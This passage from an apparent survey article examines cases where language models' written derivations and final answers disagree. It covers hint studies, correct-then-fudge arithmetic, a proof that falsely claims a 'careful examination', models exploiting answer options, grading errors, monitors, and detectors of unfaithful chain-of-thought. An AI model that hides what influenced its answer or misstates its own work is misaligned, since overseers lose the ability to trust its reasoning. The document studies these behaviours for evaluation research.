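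Young does not report how many traces reached the right option before following the hint, so these examples show that such mismatches happen, but not how common they are. Pressure from a user over several turns can also produce them.

### Deriving 18 and answering 36

The same thing can happen in arithmetic, where it's easier to see. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) wanted realistic student errors for testing tutoring software. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 a math problem and a student's wrong answer, and told it to play a confident seventh-grader whose single mistake leads naturally to that answer.

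One problem concerns a saleswoman who sells a third of her vacuum cleaners at one house, two more at the next, and half of the remainder at a third. She has 5 left. The model worked backwards. She had 10 before the last house and 12 before the second, and 12 is two-thirds of the original number:

12 ÷ 2 × 3 = 18

This is correct, but the model's target was 36. It then wrote "Wait, that's not right" and gave a new calculation:

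12 × 3 ÷ 2 = 36

The new line contains the same operations in a different order, and the model has again put the required number, 18, after the equals sign. The change doesn't reflect another method or even a recognizable student's mistake.

In another response, the model correctly solves x − 3 + 5 = 12 to get 10, then subtracts 6, a number that appears nowhere in the problem, to reach its target of 4. Ikram and colleagues call this pattern "correct-then-fudge".

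They don't report how often it occurred. A judge model gave the lowest realism score to 23.8% of the 26,584 generated solutions, but that group also includes solutions with incoherent arithmetic. The judge also missed some cases. It accepted a solution that correctly finds a required speed of 90 miles per hour, then switches to 60 because the driver had already been going at 60.

These responses are good evidence that a model can write a correct derivation but give an answer the derivation doesn't support, when the model has some other reason to give that answer. They are weak evidence about ordinary tests, because the model was following instructions to answer incorrectly, and a question like the capacitor one comes with no such instructions. However, a wrong label in the training data could also lead a model to a particular wrong answer without any instruction.

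Ikram and colleagues also found the opposite effect when they gave models the beginning of a student's flawed solution and told them to continue it without correcting anything. On 587 problems, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the student's wrong answer 21.6% of the time and the correct answer 70.4% of the time. So a model's own ability to solve the problem can override a written derivation, just as a bad influence can. However, the model may have corrected the error in its written continuation, in which case the final answer could still have followed from the text.

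### Cases without a planted hint

This view would explain little about normal use if it applied only to prompts that mention a professor or an answer key. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, therefore looked for similar behavior in plainly worded questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of comparison questions in which the correct answer to one is yes and to the other is no. For example, one question asks whether a film came out later than another, and the second question swaps the films.

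Some models gave the same answer to a question and to a version with the two places swapped. Asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared hemispheres and answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. When the places were swapped, the right answer was yes, but it answered no in 126 of 200. In one of those 126 responses, its stated reason was that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents.

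A pair counted as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points, its answers to that type of question leaned towards yes or no overall, and the version it got wrong was the one whose correct answer went against that lean. The rate was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking trace. Earlier versions of the study had rates between 3.2% and 19.6%, and better filtering of ambiguous questions lowered them.

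In most of these pairs, the model changed its facts or its line of argument to suit the answer, so the derivation and the answer agreed. In a less common pattern, closer to the capacitor response, the model reasoned identically about both versions but did not reverse its yes-or-no answer.

The new wording may have led the model to recall different facts, and Arcuschin and colleagues can't fully rule this out. But recall can't be the whole explanation, because for a typical model, about 18% of the unfaithful pairs involved a change of argument with no such inconsistency in the facts. Probes also detected part of the bias in a model's activations before it began to reason.

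Their study of mathematical proofs is closer to technical work. They took 215 problems from the Putnam competition, a hard university mathematics exam, leaving out those with easily guessed answers. They kept only the responses with correct final answers, used one model to identify the critical steps and another to look for steps that were clearly illogical but presented as sound, and checked the flagged responses by hand.

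One problem asks for which positive integers n the equation

2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ

has a solution in positive integers a, b and c. The answer is n = 1 only. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without a thinking trace, found a solution for n = 1. For n = 2 it tried a = 1 and b = 2, which gives 14 = 4 × 3.5, and 3.5 isn't a perfect square. It then claimed that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upwards. It had examined one pair of numbers for one value of n.

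Three checks suggest that these shortcuts are not accidents. The shortcuts also appeared on the 2024 exam, which took place after the models' training data ended, so memorized solutions don't fully explain them. The strongest models classified the same steps as illogical when prompted about them in a separate conversation. When Arcuschin and colleagues reran problems that had produced a confirmed shortcut, a shortcut appeared 65% of the time, compared with 18.8% normally. Models with thinking traces took fewer shortcuts than those without.

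The derivation doesn't prove the answer, so it can't have justified it. But the steps may still reflect how the model reached the answer, since they roughly show it trying a small case, guessing the pattern, and stopping. The claim of a careful examination is false. The final answer is right and agrees with the stated conclusion, so there is no mismatch even though the derivation is wrong. The example supports the idea that models can reach answers without adequate derivations, which is weaker than the claim that they override good ones.

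### Can reasoning leave out an influence and still matter?

The main objection to the hint test is that reasoning can be incomplete without being idle. Zaman and Srivastava tested this by measuring how much of a hint's effect passes through the text. They considered chains of thought that never mentioned the hint and split its influence into two parts. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the hinted answer:

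direct effect = p(prompt with hint, original chain) − p(original prompt, original chain)

indirect effect = p(original prompt, chain written with hint) − p(original prompt, original chain)

In the capacitor example, the direct effect is measured by keeping the derivation of 0.9 J and adding the professor's note. The indirect effect is measured by removing the note but keeping the derivation the model wrote while the note was there. If that derivation had no effect on the answer, the indirect effect would be zero.

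The professor hint partly worked through the text, even though the text didn't mention it. This indirect effect was reliably different from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, and was often about as large as the direct effect. When a tag in the prompt contained the answer, the direct effect was generally larger. This makes sense, because a model can copy a letter from a tag without reasoning about it.

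The result for Qwen3 32B, a larger model that writes a thinking trace, fits the second view better. The indirect effect of the tag was negative, meaning that the reasoning the model wrote with the tag present made the tagged answer less likely once the tag was removed. This would be expected if the reasoning supported another option and the tag overrode it, as in the anatomy response. Zaman and Srivastava say only that the text may play a suppressive role, and they don't report which answers it supported.

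They also argue that many omissions are due to limited space, since a model asked repeatedly will often mention the hint at least once. For Gemma 3 4B and the professor hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts was close to 90%. This is less impressive than it sounds. If a model mentioned the hint in only 10% of attempts, the chance of at least one mention in 16 independent attempts would still be

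1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 81%

A user normally gets one response, and it doesn't help them that another attempt might have been more open. The mediation experiment provides the better argument. Its main weakness here is that the questions tested common sense and easy science and required no long calculations.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, makes a different argument, which applies better to calculation. Most hints in these tests, such as "The answer is A", are so simple that a model can use them without thinking. *Reasoning for No Reason* raises the same concern about the Anthropic study. By contrast, a model would have to work to decode a clue written in a cipher. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that when a model needed a chain of thought to use a clue, the chain almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that the model had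 used the clue.

This is encouraging for anyone who reads traces to catch complicated behavior, but it doesn't explain the capacitor response. Choosing A because of a note, or because A comes first, requires no intermediate reasoning. METR's finding doesn't cover these influences, which are also the ones most likely to override a finished derivation.

### What hint tests can show about calculations

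The influence of a wrong hint is easier to detect in a calculation than in an answer about facts, even if the model never mentions the hint. On a factual question, a model can often find a plausible sentence in favor of any option, as DeepSeek-R1 did with the catheters. A wrong number is harder to justify. To support 0.9 mJ for the capacitor, the derivation has to lose a factor of 1,000 somewhere, and a careful reader can find the error. Without that error, the derivation ends in 0.9 J and visibly disagrees with the selected answer.

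A hint towards the right answer may not show in the written derivation. If a prompt includes "the answer is C" and the model writes a valid derivation of 0.9 J, the value in option C, its answer could depend on the hint, the derivation or both, and the text would look the same.

Hint tests can show that a planted cue changes which answer a model selects, and how often the model reports the cue. Ordinary exam questions have no planted cue, so hint tests can't show that a hidden cue caused a mismatch between derivation and answer on those questions. An option's position or a remembered answer might influence the selection in the same way, but showing that would require separate evidence.

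The published acknowledgment rates also don't show how often a cue produces a mismatch. To measure that, someone would have to take the calculation questions on which the answer changed and record whether each derivation reached the right value, the hinted value or neither. This is possible because Young has released the raw outputs of all 12 models. It would be better to start with the 198 GPQA questions, because his 300 MMLU questions include only about five per subject.

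## The view that many mismatches come from the test itself

In the anatomy response, the model chose an option that its reasoning had rejected. According to a third view, many recorded mismatches involve no such choice. The grading program may have misread a consistent response or compared it with a wrong answer key, or the options may have led the model to an answer it didn't derive. The same tools can also hide a real mismatch.

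### How a program finds the final answer

A grader has to reduce a response of perhaps several thousand words to one letter. This step is called answer extraction.

The cheapest method is pattern matching, where a program searches the response for a set phrase. *MMLU-Pro* (2024), a test with up to ten options per question, does it like this:

1. Look for "answer is" followed by a letter from A to J.
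2. If that fails, look for "Answer:" followed by a letter.
3. If that fails too, pick an option at random.

Suppose a model derives 0.9 J for the capacitor and ends with "so option C is correct". Neither pattern matches, so the program picks an option at random. It records a wrong letter three times out of four with four options, and nine times out of ten with ten. When the letter is wrong, the record shows a right derivation with a wrong answer, although the model got both right. This probably doesn't happen often. *ABCD* (2026) also falls back on a random option, but its first pattern matched more than 95% of the outputs of most models.

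Loose patterns cause other errors. The first pattern used by the pipeline in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) looks for the word "answer", a colon or space, and then any letter, so in "The answer is C" it picks out the "i" of "is". The pipeline uses its patterns only when a small language model fails to extract an answer, so this error should rarely affect a score. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a program that assumes a full stop marks the decimal point, so it can misread an energy of "0,9 J" in a German response.

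Many prompts instruct the model to put its answer in a LaTeX box so that a grading program can find it. But if the model writes "0.9 J" in the box instead of "C", a program that accepts only letters will mark it wrong. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) gives an example in which three extraction methods produced different answers from one response. One took an answer from the thinking trace, another took the option's text from the box, and a third took the "C" in a unit as the selected letter. The last error is a risk in electronics, where A stands for amperes and C for coulombs.

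A third method ignores the written answer and compares the probabilities the model gives A, B, C and D as the first token of its reply. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that this method and the written answer disagreed on 51.4% of MMLU questions for Llama2-7b-Chat, an early chat model from Meta. Some of the disagreements were refusals to answer. The model scored 41.0% on its written answers and 34.9% on first tokens. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found that written answers generally score better. A chat model often starts with a phrase such as "Sure, let's see", so the letter probabilities at that point may have little to do with the option it later names.

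Some newer studies avoid most of this problem by reading the letter probabilities after the reasoning. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) lets Qwen3-8B write up to 2,048 tokens, closes the trace, and then reads the probabilities, so if the derivation is longer than that, the letter is based on unfinished work. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) looks for the answer using 12 patterns and a search for the option's text. If these fail, it forces the model to produce a valid letter, but it reports that extraction errors are still common.

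The fourth method is to have another language model read the response. This handles unusual wording much better, but the second model may correct the answer. The instructions in *MME-CoT* (2025) tell the extractor to output a letter even if the response gives only a value, so the extractor does the symbol binding for the model. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) uses an extractor that takes the letter from the reasoning trace. If a trace reached 0.9 J and the reply gave A, this extractor would record C, and the mismatch would not appear in the results.

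Language models can also help find mismatches. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), four models vote on which option a chain of thought supports, and researchers can compare the result with the option the original model selected. The paper acknowledges that these judges can make mistakes. They also see the question, so they may sometimes solve it themselves and attribute to the derivation a conclusion it never reached.

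### How large the errors are

In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) measured extraction errors for 36 open-weight models on 15 tasks. They told every model to end its response with "Final answer:" followed by its answer. A program then extracted that answer and, on multiple-choice questions, marked it correct only if it exactly matched the key. They took the true verdicts from a large language model that agreed with human graders on 97.5% of 3,212 checks.

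This table shows how often two grading methods gave the same verdict as that model, averaged over the models tested:

| Test | Pattern matching (%) | Qwen3 14B as judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 88.1 | 98.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 88.7 | 97.0 |
| GPQA | 68.0 | 95.3 |

Pattern matching did worst on GPQA, the graduate-level science test. Qwen3 32B lost 23.8 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, while the four Gemma 3 models lost or gained no more than 0.3. The program found an answer in nearly all of Qwen's responses. Answers it found but failed to match with the key accounted for 23.3 points of the loss, and answers it couldn't find accounted for the other 0.5. For example, "C. 0.9 J" would not match a key that contained only "C".

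Errors of this size could easily outnumber real mismatches between derivation and selection. A researcher who checked the derivations by hand but took the selections from this program could record a mismatch rate of around 20% for a model that always chose the option it derived. This program was strict, though, and more lenient ones should do better. The number extractor in *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) could have picked up numbers that weren't the model's answer, but people checked the items one by one and found no such errors.

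Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, gives a good example of an error that looks like a last-step slip. He gave eight open-weight models, or modes of a model, each question eight times. On multiple-choice questions, the Gemma 3 models sometimes returned a value they had calculated instead of a letter. The grader couldn't match these responses to an option and scored them as wrong:

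| Model | GPQA Diamond, no matching option (%) | MMLU-Pro, no matching option (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning on | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning on | 0.4 | 0.0 |

For Gemma 3 12B on GPQA Diamond, that is about 111 of 1,584 responses. Before Althoubi removed such responses, one model appeared to have given 20 different answers to a test with four options. A response that derives 0.9 J and answers "0.9 J" is consistent, though it breaks the format. Althoubi doesn't report how many of the values were right. Some may have matched none of the options, in which case the model made an error or declined to pick an option it hadn't derived.

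### What models do with the options

The options themselves can also separate an answer from its derivation. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested this with 27 models and 15 sets of questions. They compared these formats:

- The model sees the question and the options, reasons, and selects one.
- The model sees only the question and gives its own answer.
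- The model sees only the options and tries to guess the right one.
- The model reasons from the question alone, then sees the options and selects one.
- One option in any of the formats with options is replaced by a version of "none of the above".

They report that all models above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they could see the options while reasoning. OpenAI's o3, whose size is not public, can't have gained that much because it already scored 77.34% without options.

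Some gain is inevitable, since a model can guess. If a model's accuracy without options is F and each question has k options, random guessing on its failures would give

expected score = F + (1 − F) / k

For o3 and four options, the expected score is 0.7734 + 0.2266 / 4, or about 83%. Raman and colleagues call anything above the expected score "exploitation". Nearly all the models scored higher with visible options than guessing would predict, and reasoning models generally gained the most.

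A model can also calculate a slightly wrong value and pick the nearest option. If it derives 0.88 J for the capacitor and answers C, it gets the mark, although strictly its answer doesn't match its derivation. Raman and colleagues looked at questions that a model got right with options and wrong without them. Choosing the option nearest to the model's own answer explained about 23% of these cases for reasoning models and 86% for Gemma 3 12B, a weaker model without a thinking trace. Reasoning models must therefore get most of their gain from having options in other ways, such as testing each option in an equation or ruling options out.

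Part of the gain may come from stricter grading of the answers given without options. Raman and colleagues say they round the true value to the precision the model reports. But their published code converts a whole number such as 23 to 23.0, then rounds the true value to one decimal place. If the true value is 22.6, the code marks 23 as wrong. With options, the same model could choose 22.6 and be right, so their figures are better read as an upper limit on how much the models exploit the options.

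The 2026 conference version, *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, found that wrong selections can be misleading too: the option a model chooses often gives a false picture of its actual mistake, even though test writers often base wrong options on common mistakes. Only the derivation can show whether a model that selects 1.8 J for the capacitor forgot the ½ or made an unrelated slip, reached 1.6 J and chose the nearest number.

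### Answering without the question

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models the answer options without the questions for 1,000 items from each of three tests: ARC (school science), MMLU and SuperGPQA (graduate-level subjects). Every model scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC. Letting the models reason first significantly improved their scores in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and test.

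Some successes came from flaws in the questions. One question was about what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the car engine because the other items belong in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a kitchen item, such as a gas stove, the model wrongly picked the glass bottle.

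Balepur and colleagues read 180 traces from three models and found that, besides using shallow clues, the models often guessed the missing question and then answered it. On ARC, when a model made such a guess and chose the right option, its guess had the same meaning as the original question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose the wrong option. A model may have seen some of the questions in training, although none of the guesses reproduced an original exactly.

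So a model can choose the right letter without deriving the answer, even on a test meant to require a derivation. This helps explain how a model could write a wrong derivation and still choose correctly. It does less to explain the capacitor response, where the derivation is right and the letter is wrong. Traces that failed to support the selected option were also rare in this study, even though the models had no question to reason about.

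### Reasoning first and seeing the options later

The two-stage format in Raman and colleagues' study separates the derivation from the selection. In the first stage, the model sees only the capacitor question and derives 0.9 J, so the options can't influence the result. In the second stage, it sees the options and must answer with a single token, so it has no room to solve the problem again. If the model is right in the first stage but marked wrong in the second, the error must lie in how it matched 0.9 J to option C or in how the grader read the letter.

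Raman and colleagues report how often models were right without options and then selected the wrong one:

| Model | Right answer, then wrong option (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 9.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 40.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 67.5 |

At face value, this result is the best evidence so far for the last-step view. But it is hard to believe that Qwen2.5 32B finds its own answer in a list far less reliably than Llama 3 8B, an older and much smaller model. The color questions in the work by Wiegreffe and colleagues required a similar step, and many small models answered them almost perfectly.

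A more likely explanation is that the one-token format doesn't suit some models. The grader reads the probabilities right after "Answer:", where a model may be about to start a boxed answer or repeat the value. Raman and colleagues seem to regard these failures as a nuisance too. When they estimate exploitation, they count a question as correct if the model solved it either without options or in the two-stage format.

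The method also doesn't work well for reasoning models, because they can't be limited to one token. They reason again once they see the options and may then change their answer. A better version for current models would keep the first answer, let the model write without a length limit in the second stage, and have someone check whether the selected option matches the first answer.

### Wrong answer keys and right answers marked wrong

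A grading program can extract the letter or value correctly and still mark a right answer wrong. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review apparent errors on six physics benchmarks. They attributed each one to the model, the grader, or the benchmark (wrong reference answers or ambiguous questions).

On the three benchmarks drawn from existing exercises and exams, the physicists blamed the grader or the benchmark for 148 of 152 apparent errors. Only four were the model's fault. In one case, four identical balls of weight P are stacked and tied with a rope, and the question asks for the tension. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6), and the reference answer was √6P/18. These are the same:

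P / (3√6) = √6P / (3 × 6) = √6P / 18

The grader compared how the two expressions were written and gave the model zero.

For these three benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. When a strong model always "fails" a question, the answer key or grader may well be faulty, so this selection probably raised the share of false errors. The 148 cases therefore don't show that 97% of all recorded physics errors are false.

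Even so, the corrections raised scores substantially. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 26.5% to 90.2% on PHYBench, the source of the rope problem, and from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Part of each rise comes from dropping flawed questions, which left 87 of 100 on PHYBench and 116 of 202 on Humanity's Last Exam. On CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, the physicists dropped only one of 50 questions and kept the same grader, and the score still rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Repairs to the questions and reference answers must therefore account for nearly all of that rise.

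These errors produce false mismatches whenever someone grades the reasoning separately from the answer. A reviewer would accept the derivation of P/(3√6), see that the answer scored zero, and conclude that the model went wrong at the end.

Asking the question again doesn't expose a bad key. Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same question agree. For a question with n wrong answers, of which nₐ give the particular answer a, the measure is

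C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Althoubi concludes that reasoning concentrates a model's errors. On GPQA Diamond, the average concentration for Qwen3 8B was 0.650 with reasoning off and 0.771 with it on. A faulty answer key would have a similar effect, because a model that reasons better would reach the true answer more often and be marked wrong each time. Faulty keys are unlikely to be the full explanation, since concentration rose in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks, but the possibility makes repeated agreement on a "wrong" answer weak evidence of a model error.

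### Problems with measures of faithfulness

Some measures of faithfulness have similar faults. Lanham and colleagues compared a model's answers with and without a chain of thought. If the answer stayed the same, they took this as a sign that the reasoning was post-hoc. (Their tests that cut the reasoning short are a separate method.)

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, pointed out that a model with a strong preference for A will also give the same answer both times. They tested three families of open models and corrected for this preference as follows:

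1. Find the share of questions on which the answer is the same with and without a chain of thought. Call this U.
2. Ask the questions without a chain of thought, shuffle the options, and ask again. Find the share on which the model picks the same letter both times. Call this N.
3. Divide U by N.

Three imaginary models show what this does on a test with four options:

| Model | U | N | U / N |
|---|---|---|---|
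| Always answers A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Guesses at random | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Always right | 1 | 0.25 | 4 |

The original measure gives a model that always answers A the same score as one that is always right, while the corrected measure gives them different scores. In the real data, the correction removed most of the extra unfaithfulness that the smaller, weaker models seemed to show compared with the stronger ones, which means that much of their original score reflected a preference for certain letters.

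However, the corrected measure is highest for a model that is always right, which is odd for a measure of unfaithfulness. Bentham and colleagues found that it rose with accuracy (R² = 0.74, compared with 0.025 before the correction) and doubted that it measures faithfulness at all. The table suggests that some of this correlation comes from how the measure is calculated. An unchanged answer also isn't necessarily a sign of unfaithfulness, since the question may be easy enough for the model to solve before it writes anything.

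### Detectors that fail on wrong answers

Automatic detectors are designed to classify the reasoning in a single response as faithful or unfaithful. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, July 2026) checked several of them against human labels for 1,303 responses from four models. The labels come from FaithCoT-Bench, a set of logic, algebra, biology and general knowledge questions. People had labeled 340 of the responses unfaithful, and 233 of those (69%) had wrong answers.

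One detector removes each step of the reasoning in turn and measures how much the probability of the answer changes. Another asks GPT-4o-mini to rate the response. Angdembay and colleagues scored detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random unfaithful response as more suspicious than a random faithful one. A score of 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

| Detector | Right answers | Wrong answers |
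|---|---|---|
| Removing steps | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| Model judge | 0.830 | 0.679 |

The step-removal scores cover only two of the four models. On right answers, this detector did clearly worse than chance, probably because a model that can solve the problem can recover when a step is missing, and the detector then flags its sound reasoning as unfaithful. Unchanged answers are hard to interpret for the same reason. On wrong answers, none of the simpler detectors did measurably better than chance, though the samples were too small to rule out a modest effect.

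A baseline that assumes every wrong answer came with unfaithful reasoning scored 0.696 overall. None of the simpler detectors scored higher, and only the model judge did, at 0.782. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) also found model judges stronger on the algebra questions, where one classified 73.7% of responses correctly, compared with 53.2% for a detector based on the answer's probabilities.

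There are also reasons to doubt the human labels. Angdembay and colleagues think it plausible that the labelers could see whether each answer was right, which may have made them more suspicious of wrong ones. The dataset's documentation also reversed the codes for right and wrong answers until late July 2026, so anyone who relied on it would have swapped the two columns above.

This makes it hard to sort mismatches automatically. Detectors do worst on responses with wrong answers, such as one that derives 0.9 J and answers A. A program may well detect that 0.9 J and A disagree, but current detectors can't reliably determine whether the derivation influenced the choice at all.

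### Which mismatches remain

Most of these errors disappear if someone reads the full response and compares its stated result with the option it selects. A faulty answer key can't affect this comparison because it doesn't use one, and a human reader won't mistake the "A" in "A capacitor" for the selected option. The rope problem and the Gemma 3 responses that gave a matching value instead of a letter would no longer count as mismatches.

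Several earlier examples are still real mismatches, including the anatomy response, the vacuum cleaner solution, and the response in which Claude Opus 4.6 answered 48 because of a wrong label in its training data. A bad answer key can therefore create a false mismatch when used for grading and a real one when used for training.

The evidence from GSM8K is mixed. Song and colleagues read some of the responses in which models refused to choose "Something else", so at least those mismatches were real. Their minimum rates with eleven options are less certain, because a program extracted the selections and may have missed the right option in some responses.

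## How often the two disagree, and what raises the rate

Mismatches that remain after reading the full response seem to be rare on ordinary problems. The cleanest count comes from *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). They tested four open-weight models that write thinking traces on GSM8K and on MATH500, a set of 500 harder competition problems. The models were Qwen3-4B and R1-8B, R1-14B and R1-32B, which are smaller than DeepSeek-R1 and which DeepSeek trained on its output. A small verifier model checked whether each response's trace ended in the right value and whether its final answer gave that value.

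| Model | GSM8K: right trace, wrong answer (%) | GSM8K: wrong trace, right answer (%) | MATH500: right trace, wrong answer (%) | MATH500: wrong trace, right answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| R1-8B | 0.7 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| R1-14B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| R1-32B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The capacitor response would count as a correct trace with a wrong answer. The highest rate for that combination was 0.7%, or about nine of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K's usual test set. On MATH500, the four models produced one such case in total.

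Responses with a right trace but a wrong answer make up a larger share of failures than of all responses. R1-32B got 5.5% of the GSM8K problems wrong, and about one in eleven of those wrong answers followed a right trace. Someone who reads only wrong answers will therefore see mismatches more often than the base rate suggests.

These figures are rough. The verifier has only 0.5 billion parameters, and misreading one response in 150 would be enough to produce the 0.7%. It may also have missed some mismatches, and the count leaves out responses whose trace and answer give two different wrong values. The paper also doesn't explain why Qwen3-4B gets 96.0% of the unaltered GSM8K problems right in this count but 57.7% in a later experiment. A rate below 1% is still plausible for short numerical problems that the models can mostly solve. It may not hold for lettered questions, because none of these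 responses had to match a value to an option.

### Newer models and lettered questions

*Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (Santano, 2026) reports rates of up to 26% for newer models, but most of the responses behind that figure contain no real derivation. Claude Opus 4.6 read each transcript and flagged it if the answer didn't follow from the reasoning. On 100 multiple-choice questions about which stage of a model's development a text came from, it flagged 26% of responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, 15% from DeepSeek V4 Pro and 7% from gpt-oss-120b. On open-ended ethical questions, the rates were 1.0%, 0.9% and 10.0%, respectively.

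In most of the flagged responses, the reasoning was missing or too thin to support the answer. One response from DeepSeek, for example, had an empty trace followed by "(B) No", so it had no derivation that could disagree with the answer.

One of Gemini's responses is closer to the capacitor case. The model saw part of a software build file, and its visible reasoning first leaned towards "pretraining" but ended in favor of "evaluation", yet it answered "pretraining". Santano received only a summary of Gemini's reasoning, however, so the full trace may have returned to "pretraining" before the answer.

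Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview gives a frequency for one kind of conflict, "answer thrashing", in which a model repeatedly writes a word or number it is trying to avoid, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with 48. Anthropic estimates that this happens in about 0.01% of training transcripts, and about 70% less often in Mythos Preview than in Opus 4.6. The model usually recovers, so even fewer transcripts end in a wrong answer for this reason. Anthropic also found thrashing over variable names in code, and now thinks that memorized sequences in general can cause it, not only wrong answer labels. The overall rate of mismatches could be higher than this estimate, because a model can also change its answer without visible thrashing.

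### A mistake planted in the reasoning

The rate of disagreement rises steeply when someone tampers with the trace. For each problem, Phan and colleagues had GPT-5 write the opening lines of a trace, ending in an arithmetic mistake. They put these lines at the start of the trace of the model being tested and let that model continue.

In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns

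(16 − 3 − 4) × $2 = $18

The planted lines contain the error 3 + 4 = 6. R1-32B continued from there, calculated that 10 eggs were left, and ended its trace with $20. In its reply, the model reworked the problem with 3 + 4 = 7 and answered $18, without mentioning that the trace had reached a different amount.

Here a wrong derivation comes before a right answer, the reverse of the capacitor response. The three R1 models did this on 55% to 77% of the GSM8K problems and 41% to 58% of the MATH500 problems. Phan and colleagues call it "hidden self-correction", although in the ducks example only the reason for the correction is hidden. The reply includes the corrected sum as a second derivation, which agrees with the answer.

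Planted mistakes make more traces wrong, but that doesn't explain the whole rise. On the unaltered GSM8K problems, R1-32B gave a right answer after about 9% of wrong traces. With planted mistakes, it did so after at least 74%. Phan and colleagues infer that the models can catch errors but rarely do so in their own reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the wrong traces come from different problems. A model that goes wrong without a planted mistake probably finds the problem hard, so it is likely to go wrong again in the reply. The planted mistakes are simple slips in problems that the model can usually solve.

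Qwen3-4B corrected the mistake before the trace ended on 42.7% of the GSM8K problems, compared with under 6% for the R1 models. This left fewer mistakes to correct in the reply, and the model gave a right answer after a wrong trace on only 20.1% of the problems.

### Did the models remember the answers or ignore the trace?

GSM8K is public, so the models might have seen its answers in training. To test this, Phan and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite the problems with new names, settings and numbers. In one problem, Janet's eggs became Carlos's oranges, and the right answer changed from 18 to 16.

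They also tested whether the models were ignoring the trace and solving the problem afresh from the question. In one version they hid the question, leaving only the faulty trace. In another they made the reply begin, "Based on my thinking above". The table shows how often a right answer followed a wrong trace:

| Model | Original problems (%) | Rewritten problems (%) | Question hidden (%) | Reply refers to the trace (%) |
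|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1 | 48.7 | 12.1 | 12.2 |
| R1-8B | 55.1 | 68.5 | 41.4 | 31.6 |
| R1-14B | 77.4 | 71.2 | 62.0 | 55.3 |
| R1-32B | 74.0 | 71.6 | 66.8 | 62.6 |

On the rewritten problems, the disagreement rates stayed close to the originals for the two larger models and rose for the others. This is good evidence against memorized answers as the cause of the disagreement.

The results with the question hidden don't settle whether the model relied on the trace's calculations. The faulty trace in the ducks example still contains all the numbers needed to solve the problem again (16 eggs, 3 for breakfast, 4 for muffins and a price of $2). The model must have taken these numbers from the trace, but it could have ignored the calculations. The opening phrase lowered R1-8B's rate on GSM8K from 55.1% to 31.6% and R1-32B's on MATH500 from 53.8% to 32.2%, so how the reply begins partly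 determines whether the model keeps the trace's conclusion or recalculates.

Phan and colleagues also looked for a sign of the correction in the models' activations. They took GSM8K training problems that a model answered correctly both with and without a planted mistake. At each layer, they averaged the activations over the tokens of the reply, and then computed

v = average of (activations with the mistake − activations without it)

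The result, v, is a direction in the model's activations called the critique vector. When it was translated into the tokens it makes more likely, the top ones included "Wait" and "however" for R1-32B and "wrongly" and "Nope" for Qwen3-4B.

They then added v to the activations at one layer while the model was writing. On the GSM8K problems with planted mistakes, this raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting v lowered it to just over 50%. Adding v also made the models better at finding mistakes in solutions they hadn't written, usually by a few percentage points.

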